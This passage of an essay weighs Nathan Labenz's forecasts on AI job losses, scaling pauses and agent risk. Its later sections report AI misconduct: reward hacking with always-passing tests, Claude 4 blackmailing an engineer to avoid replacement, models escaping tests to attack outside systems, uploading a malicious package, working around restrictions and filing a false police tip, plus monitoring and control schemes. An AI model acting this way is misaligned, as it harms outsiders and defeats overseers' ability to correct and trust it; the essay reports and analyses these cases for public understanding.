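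The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued that AI's effects were still so modest because the models weren't good enough, and that blaming people's habits was "cope". Labenz replied that the models' limits and people's habits both mattered, but that the human bottleneck was very real. The answer probably varies by job. Reid's account of Fin supports Labenz on customer service, while Epoch AI's finding that no model met its staff's standard supports Patel on research. Labenz could explain away any missed forecast by blaming slow managers, so it helps that he gave a date of 2027 or 2028. He didn't say what would count as "undeniable", though, and he might count a large fall in entry-level hiring even if unemployment stayed normal.

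### The case against him

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, makes one of the best-informed objections. Lichtenberg (2026) reported his findings that July in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He argued that AI's capabilities are still too uneven for it to replace whole workers. There is no occupation on the Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task, and people who know a subject well get better results from it. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

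McCrory's data suggest that mass displacement has not begun. They are less informative about new graduates, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and a new graduate may not have had one. Labenz's prediction also doesn't depend on AI doing every task. If AI does two thirds of a support team's work, the employer may need only a third of the agents, even though none of their jobs is fully automated.

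Dario Amodei, McCrory's chief executive, drew a hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and they become ten times as productive. That works only if someone wants ten times the output, which Labenz doubts is true of customer service.

A deeper problem is that many jobs don't divide as neatly as a queue of tickets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* draws on *Messy Jobs* (2026), in which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to be done together. A radiologist, for example, reads a scan, checks it against the patient's history, judges the urgency and signs the report. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Regulators have since cleared more than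 500 AI imaging products, but radiologists are in short supply, partly because the population is ageing.

Labenz's argument is strongest for work that can be split into separate tasks. He advises people to avoid jobs in which many employees do the same thing to a fixed standard, because companies can test AI on those most easily. Call centres and routine claims processing fit that description far better than radiology or senior engineering.

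Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, goes further and expects agents to create work. He told Platformer that AI produces the first 80% of a professional's work, while the expertise and most of the value are in the last 20%. He had recently asked an agent to find the chief information officers of 50 companies, which took at most half an hour, and then spent two hours emailing them. The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026) reports that Box has created 13 new job categories because of AI and will soon have more than 3,000 staff.

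Levie's example shows how cheap research can lead to work that nobody would otherwise have started. The example is about sales, and a growing company almost always wants more sales, whereas few companies want more complaints or tax returns. In Labenz's terms, Levie has described a business with elastic demand. Box also expects agents to increase use of its product, which gives Levie a commercial reason for optimism.

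In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects mainly to the timing. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations take time to adopt even transformative technologies. He does expect jobs to change radically, and says his framework might fail if AI began to improve itself. The call-centre figures support his view so far. But slow adoption only gives people more time to adjust, and a support team whose workload has stopped growing will still shrink as AI resolves more of its tickets.

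Erik Brynjolfsson, the first author of the study of young workers, disagrees with Labenz about AI's eventual effect on employment. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted much more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate within its historical range. He expects demand for senior programmers to stay high, and wants tax policy to stop favouring machines over workers. He put current productivity growth at just over 2% a year, which is strong by recent standards but far below the 7% that would result from automating half of all work in a decade.

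Both men could be right about individual occupations, since engineers and support agents could become fewer while other jobs grew. They disagree about whether enough new work will appear for the people displaced. Labenz said in January that he doesn't believe there will always be work for humans. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's writing on "zero marginal product" workers, whom firms dismissed without losing much output in the recession that began in 2007. But that episode also supports Brynjolfsson, because American unemployment fell below 4% before the end of the 2010s. Labenz's reason why people wouldn't find new jobs this time is that AI would compete with them for those jobs too.

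## How does he connect the loss of jobs to larger dangers from AI?

Labenz worries more about people losing control of AI systems than about job loss, and he connects the two because the same kind of agent could cause both. An agent that can do weeks of work unsupervised can replace an employee. It could also do the research that produces stronger AI, or cause serious harm before anyone checks its work. He would therefore like people to use existing models much more while AI companies hold back from training far more powerful ones.

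### Adopt widely, scale slowly

His motto for this is "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". Hyperscaling means training a model with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as the last one. He explained the motto most fully in mid-2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. He thought one more generation of models would probably be safe as well as useful. After that he expected to favour a pause, so that research on understanding and controlling the models could catch up. He said he wasn't ready to chain himself to a fence over the next training run, but might be over a later one.

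He argued that a pause would still leave much to gain. His example was Harvey, a legal AI company for which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further on legal material. Labenz guessed that this took 10 to 20% more computing power and a lot of patient work deciding what good legal answers look like. As he recalled, evaluators preferred the new model's answers to the original's more than 90% of the time.

By September 2025 he was "saying this less lately", but he still preferred slow, job-by-job automation that society could absorb, which was one of his reasons for the motto. The weakness in this reasoning is that automation would be slow because AI is hard to fit to each job, and accelerating adoption means making that easier. Labenz himself expects call centres to change very quickly.

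His other reason is that narrow systems are easier to control. In early 2024 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, in *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs*, that a self-driving car can't take over the world because it can only do one thing. He called a system that can do science and pursue any long-range goal "a whole different kind of animal". He later called this idea "safety through narrowness" in The Cognitive Revolution's *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, while discussing a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for many specialised AI services in place of one general superintelligence. An AI that folds proteins better than any human may surprise people about proteins, but it can't do anything else.

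The distinction works well for cars and proteins, but much less well for the agents that Labenz expects to take office jobs. Claude Code and Fin run on general models, and businesses want them because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated. Businesses that widely adopt such agents are adopting general AI, even when each agent has a narrow job.

An obvious objection to the motto is that adoption pays for scaling, since every subscription gives an AI company more money for its next model. Labenz doesn't seem to have answered this directly. In 2024 he imagined "some government action or some agreement" under which companies would use their computing power to serve customers instead of training much larger models. Without a limit like that, the extra revenue would almost certainly go toward bigger training runs. Labenz told Torenberg about a leaked Anthropic fundraising document from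 around 2023, in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. When he asked Joe Hudson, an executive coach whose clients include OpenAI's Sam Altman, whether any developer would ever stop because it couldn't continue responsibly, Hudson said no.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed him in 2024, said that training gets cheaper every year, so a long pause might only give less careful people time to build something dangerous. Labenz replied that the public would need at least a couple of years to catch up with Google and OpenAI, because gathering the data and finding the efficiencies takes very skilled teams. His later remarks suggest it could take less time. In September 2025 he said that the best openly available Chinese models were clearly better than anything on the market a year before. Well-funded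 companies built those models, not hobbyists, but if a pause left such companies out, they might catch up in only a year.

### From automated software to automated research

AI research involves programming, so an agent that takes over programming also takes over part of AI research. If AI systems did all of that research, each generation could help build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Labenz believes the leading companies have been aiming for this for years, and it makes him uneasy because they still can't reliably predict or control the models they have.

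His main evidence in September 2025 was a figure OpenAI published with its o3 model. Earlier models could make a low-to-middling single-digit percentage of the code changes that OpenAI's research engineers had made, while o3 could make about 40%. Labenz assumed that these were the easier changes, but thought the share might be starting to rise steeply. He imagined a company going from a few hundred research engineers to an unlimited number overnight. He acknowledged that GPT-5 had barely improved on o3's score.

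A score of 40% is still well short of that point. Suppose the changes o3 can make take up 40% of the engineers' coding time, and the model makes them instantly and perfectly. The engineers still have to do the other 60%, so they finish at most 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6). At 90%, they could finish ten times as fast. Coding is also only part of research. Someone has to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and Epoch AI and METR both found in November 2026 that the newest models were still weak at work that needs this kind of judgement.

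The danger could arise even if no programmer lost a job. AI companies might keep hiring developers while agents do more and more of the research, so employment figures would give little warning.

By August 2026 he thought the process had probably started. In his introduction to *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he described "what sure seems to be the beginning of recursive self-improvement". A week before he recorded the episode, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development.

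Labenz discussed the letter with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running commentary on AI. Mowshowitz wanted limits on training runs and on the computing power companies can devote to unreleased models. He thought delaying public releases might not slow development, and would widen the gap between what companies use internally and what everyone else can see. His proposal is close to Labenz's motto, since people could keep adopting the released models while companies waited to develop the next generation.

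Labenz asked Mowshowitz when he would go further and campaign for a global pause. One of Mowshowitz's conditions was large-scale automation of AI research and recursive self-improvement, which Labenz had just said seemed to be beginning. But Labenz didn't call for a pause in his introduction. He relayed Mowshowitz's view that no path is truly low-risk, and that the best course for now is to moderate the race so that safety research has more time. In 2024 Labenz had expected to endorse a pause after one more generation of models. Several have come out since, so either he has become less worried about scaling or he no longer thinks a pause is realistic. His rising optimism about safety techniques, described below, suggests that he has become at least somewhat less worried.

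### Longer tasks and rare harm

Labenz also worries about agents doing ordinary work. Developers train them partly by rewarding successful attempts. This can lead to reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted. He told Torenberg that Claude was notorious for writing software tests that always pass, whatever the code does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude 4 had access to an engineer's email and learned that the company planned to replace it with a less ethical model. It found evidence that the engineer was having an affair and used it to blackmail the engineer. Labenz accepts that the researchers set this up, but thinks people dismiss such results too quickly, given that a billion users are starting to connect AI to their own email.

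Developers reduce these behaviours, but Labenz is troubled that the behaviours never get to zero. He recalled that Anthropic had cut reward hacking by about two thirds in Claude 4, and that OpenAI had reported something similar for deception in GPT-5. He expects new kinds of bad behaviour to appear and developers to mostly suppress each one, while the tasks that people delegate keep getting longer. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

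He imagined buying two weeks of work from an AI agent for $100, with a one in 10,000 chance, a figure he meant as an illustration, that the agent would attack him in some meaningful way. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If a billion people each delegated one such task a year, there would be about 100,000 attacks a year. Cutting the risk per task by two thirds would lower the 63% to about 28%, but tripling the number of tasks would bring it back to about 63%.

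Real failures probably wouldn't be independent, because millions of agents run on a few models. A flaw that appears only in unusual conditions might do nothing for months and then affect thousands of customers at once.

Labenz thinks a risk like this could stop the spread of agents even as they become more capable, because people would find it too "spooky". A firm that considered only its own average costs would probably keep using them. If an employee would cost $5,000 for the same two weeks, the agent saves $4,900 each time it succeeds. A one in 10,000 chance of harm cancels that saving only if the harm costs the firm about $49 million. Almost everyone also accepts a comparable risk by travelling by car. Labenz puts American road deaths at 30,000 a year, or about one person in 11,000. He sees agents as different because there are only so many kinds of car accident, while an agent with weeks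 to work could do things that nobody has thought of.

Mowshowitz doubts that customers will punish bad behaviour. He said o3 lied to people all the time, and they used it anyway because it was the best reasoning model in the world. That is fairly strong evidence against Labenz's prediction, although a lie in a chat window does much less harm than an attack by an agent with access to a bank account.

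One of the two ways Labenz sees to manage the risk is to have a second AI check the first. He expects people to do this because nobody can check two weeks of work every couple of hours. He points to Redwood Research, which assumes that models will sometimes act against their users and looks for ways to get useful work from them anyway. A checker that caught nine attacks in ten would cut the risk to one in 100,000, but if both AIs run on the same model, the checker may share the flaw that caused the attack. Checking also takes computing power, which Labenz said helped him understand why AI companies want so much electricity. It is therefore another way that adoption drives the build-up he wanted to slow.

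The other way is insurance. He has made a very small personal investment in the AI Underwriting Company, which is trying to price these risks and set standards for agents. He would like governments to require AI companies to carry insurance. Then, if no insurer would cover a system, perhaps nobody could deploy it. Insurance makes sense for common, moderate losses. Rare attacks are harder to insure, because insurers have no long record of claims, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

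### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, agents began to cause this kind of trouble on real systems. An OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mowshowitz, the test environment had internet access and nobody looked at it for a week. Labenz suggested that the less reckless OpenAI had been, the more frightening the model's behaviour was. Mowshowitz thought the incident showed both incompetence and a serious problem with the model.

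The incident also weakens an argument Labenz made in February, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*. He put his p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, between 10 and 90%. He had become a little more optimistic, partly because safety techniques were working better than he expected and partly because the three leading companies were "at least reasonably responsible". He hoped that several imperfect defences together might be enough. Monitoring is one of the easiest of those defences to provide, yet the hacking test was left unwatched for a week.

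Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

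In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases from real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A year earlier, Labenz had told Torenberg that he didn't want to be watched by a model that might misunderstand something in his email and report him.

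These cases support his general worry, but they don't match his scenario, in which an agent attacks its own customer. The people affected were mostly outsiders, and the models were usually pursuing a task that someone had given them. A few incidents also can't show whether one in 10,000 is a reasonable figure. That would require a count of all the tasks the agents ran, and the rate would depend on the kind of task, since an agent is far more likely to hack something during a hacking test than during a week of bookkeeping.

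Adoption didn't stop either. Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, then released a stronger model the following month. A much worse incident might still have the effect Labenz predicted.

### Life without work

Labenz is far less worried about what people would do without jobs. Around the end of 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, he said he had asked people whether they would keep their current job if they could have the same income without it, and they overwhelmingly said no. He admitted these surveys were small and very local. He imagined the working week shrinking gradually to four days, then three, then two, and thought most people would be happy to let go of work as long as they knew someone would meet their needs.

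His question shows that many people dislike their current job. It is harder to believe that they would thrive with no job at all. Someone who quits today can look for different work later, and most of their friends still have jobs. But he is right that much of the harm from unemployment comes from losing income. He also doubts that a growing "caring economy" would employ everyone who loses a job to AI, partly because patients often rate AI doctors above human ones for bedside manner.

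If most people stop earning wages, they will need another source of income. In January 2026, Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, or something like it will probably become necessary. Some trials have found that recipients work fewer hours. He considers this a good sign, though critics see it as a drawback. His view makes sense if AI is doing the work. However, the trials covered a few people in economies where almost everyone else still worked and paid taxes, so they can't show whether a country could afford UBI once most people had stopped working.

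Labenz finds it hard to see how the technology for abundance could fail to arrive, but he thinks a new social contract is much harder to predict. He compares the situation to nuclear power, which could have supplied cheap, low-carbon electricity for decades if accidents and exaggerated fears about waste hadn't put people off. He can imagine teachers' unions keeping AI out of classrooms and doctors keeping it out of hospitals, which would leave people with wonderful video games but short of almost everything else.

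He expects insecurity to produce this kind of protectionism, because people who won't eat if their job disappears have a strong reason to defend it. In September 2025 he gave the example of Josh Hawley, a US senator who had just proposed banning self-driving cars nationwide. Labenz thought it would be very hard to argue that 30,000 Americans should die each year to protect drivers' incomes. But drivers know exactly what they would lose, and the people who would otherwise die in crashes don't know that safer roads would save them. By his own reasoning, a guaranteed income would reduce drivers' opposition more than safety statistics would.

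He often says that "the scarcest resource is a positive vision for the future", and he includes himself in the criticism. He thinks the heads of AI companies say surprisingly little about the world they hope to create, although he praises Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He encourages people to write hopeful fiction, because someone at an AI company might read it and try to build what it describes. His own vision includes driverless cars, individual tutoring, expert medical advice for everyone and cures for most diseases. He mostly describes what people would receive and says much less about who would decide what they get.

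### Losing power along with work

Luke Drago, who co-wrote the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, thinks this is the central problem. He made his case in The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* (2026), an interview that Labenz republished from another podcast. Some states with large oil revenues invest little in their people, because oil pays better and the rulers can stay in power without a productive population. Drago expects AI to give governments and companies everywhere the same incentive to neglect people. People have political power partly because others need their work, so they would lose much of that power if AI did the work instead.

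UBI would keep people fed but wouldn't restore their bargaining power. The interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that pensioners produce little and democracies still protect them. Drago replied that pensioners earned that protection during decades of work, in a society that still depends on workers. He feared a world where everyone is a pensioner for life, "at the mercy of the next election". He recommends cheap, open AI models and individual control over valuable personal data. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in what he recommends.

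Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Drago takes it as evidence that strong institutions can break the curse. Norway's example is only partly reassuring about AI, because the country still needed its people to teach, build and run hospitals after it found oil.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, goes further. In June 2026 he explained the paper's argument to Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026). Companies and governments could each make sensible decisions to hand over a little more work until nothing important depended on people, even if AI never rebelled. He asked listeners to imagine being a North Korean farmer. The state would still need farmers if a machine replaced the dictator, but if machines replaced the farmers and soldiers,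 the dictator could let everyone else starve. Duvenaud expects UBI to fail eventually too, because AI systems would become better than humans at meeting whatever conditions a state set for receiving it.

Labenz gave Duvenaud the standard economic reply, that people can still earn a living at whatever they do least badly compared with machines. Duvenaud conceded that losing 99% of today's jobs might be fine, since farming once employed almost everyone and people found other work. But he thinks AI will take practically all of them, and that employing a human will then be more trouble than it's worth, just as a person who occasionally faints can be too unreliable to hire now.

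That last 1% matters because governments have a reason to educate everyone and keep them healthy as long as the economy needs a substantial number of people and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Agents in late 2026 are nowhere near removing that need. Drago's argument is the more worrying of the two in the near term, because workers can lose much of their bargaining power long before they lose all of it. For example, a call-centre union loses most of its leverage once AI can answer two thirds of the calls.

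Labenz takes these arguments seriously but doesn't claim to have an answer. In his introduction to Drago's interview he said he was fairly optimistic that people would adapt to economic change, and worried much more about losing control of AI. But the conversation had forced him to accept that things might go badly wrong even if AI systems did what their developers wanted. He called Drago's scenario "a pretty natural extrapolation" from what already happens to workers the economy no longer needs, including in parts of the United States. Later that month he said people should remain a big part of the process, so that they "retain some authorship over the future".

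That goal is hard to combine with his hopes for a life of leisure. Labenz thinks people would be happy without work if they could count on having their needs met. Today people can enforce promises like that partly by refusing to work, and he hasn't explained how they would do so without jobs.
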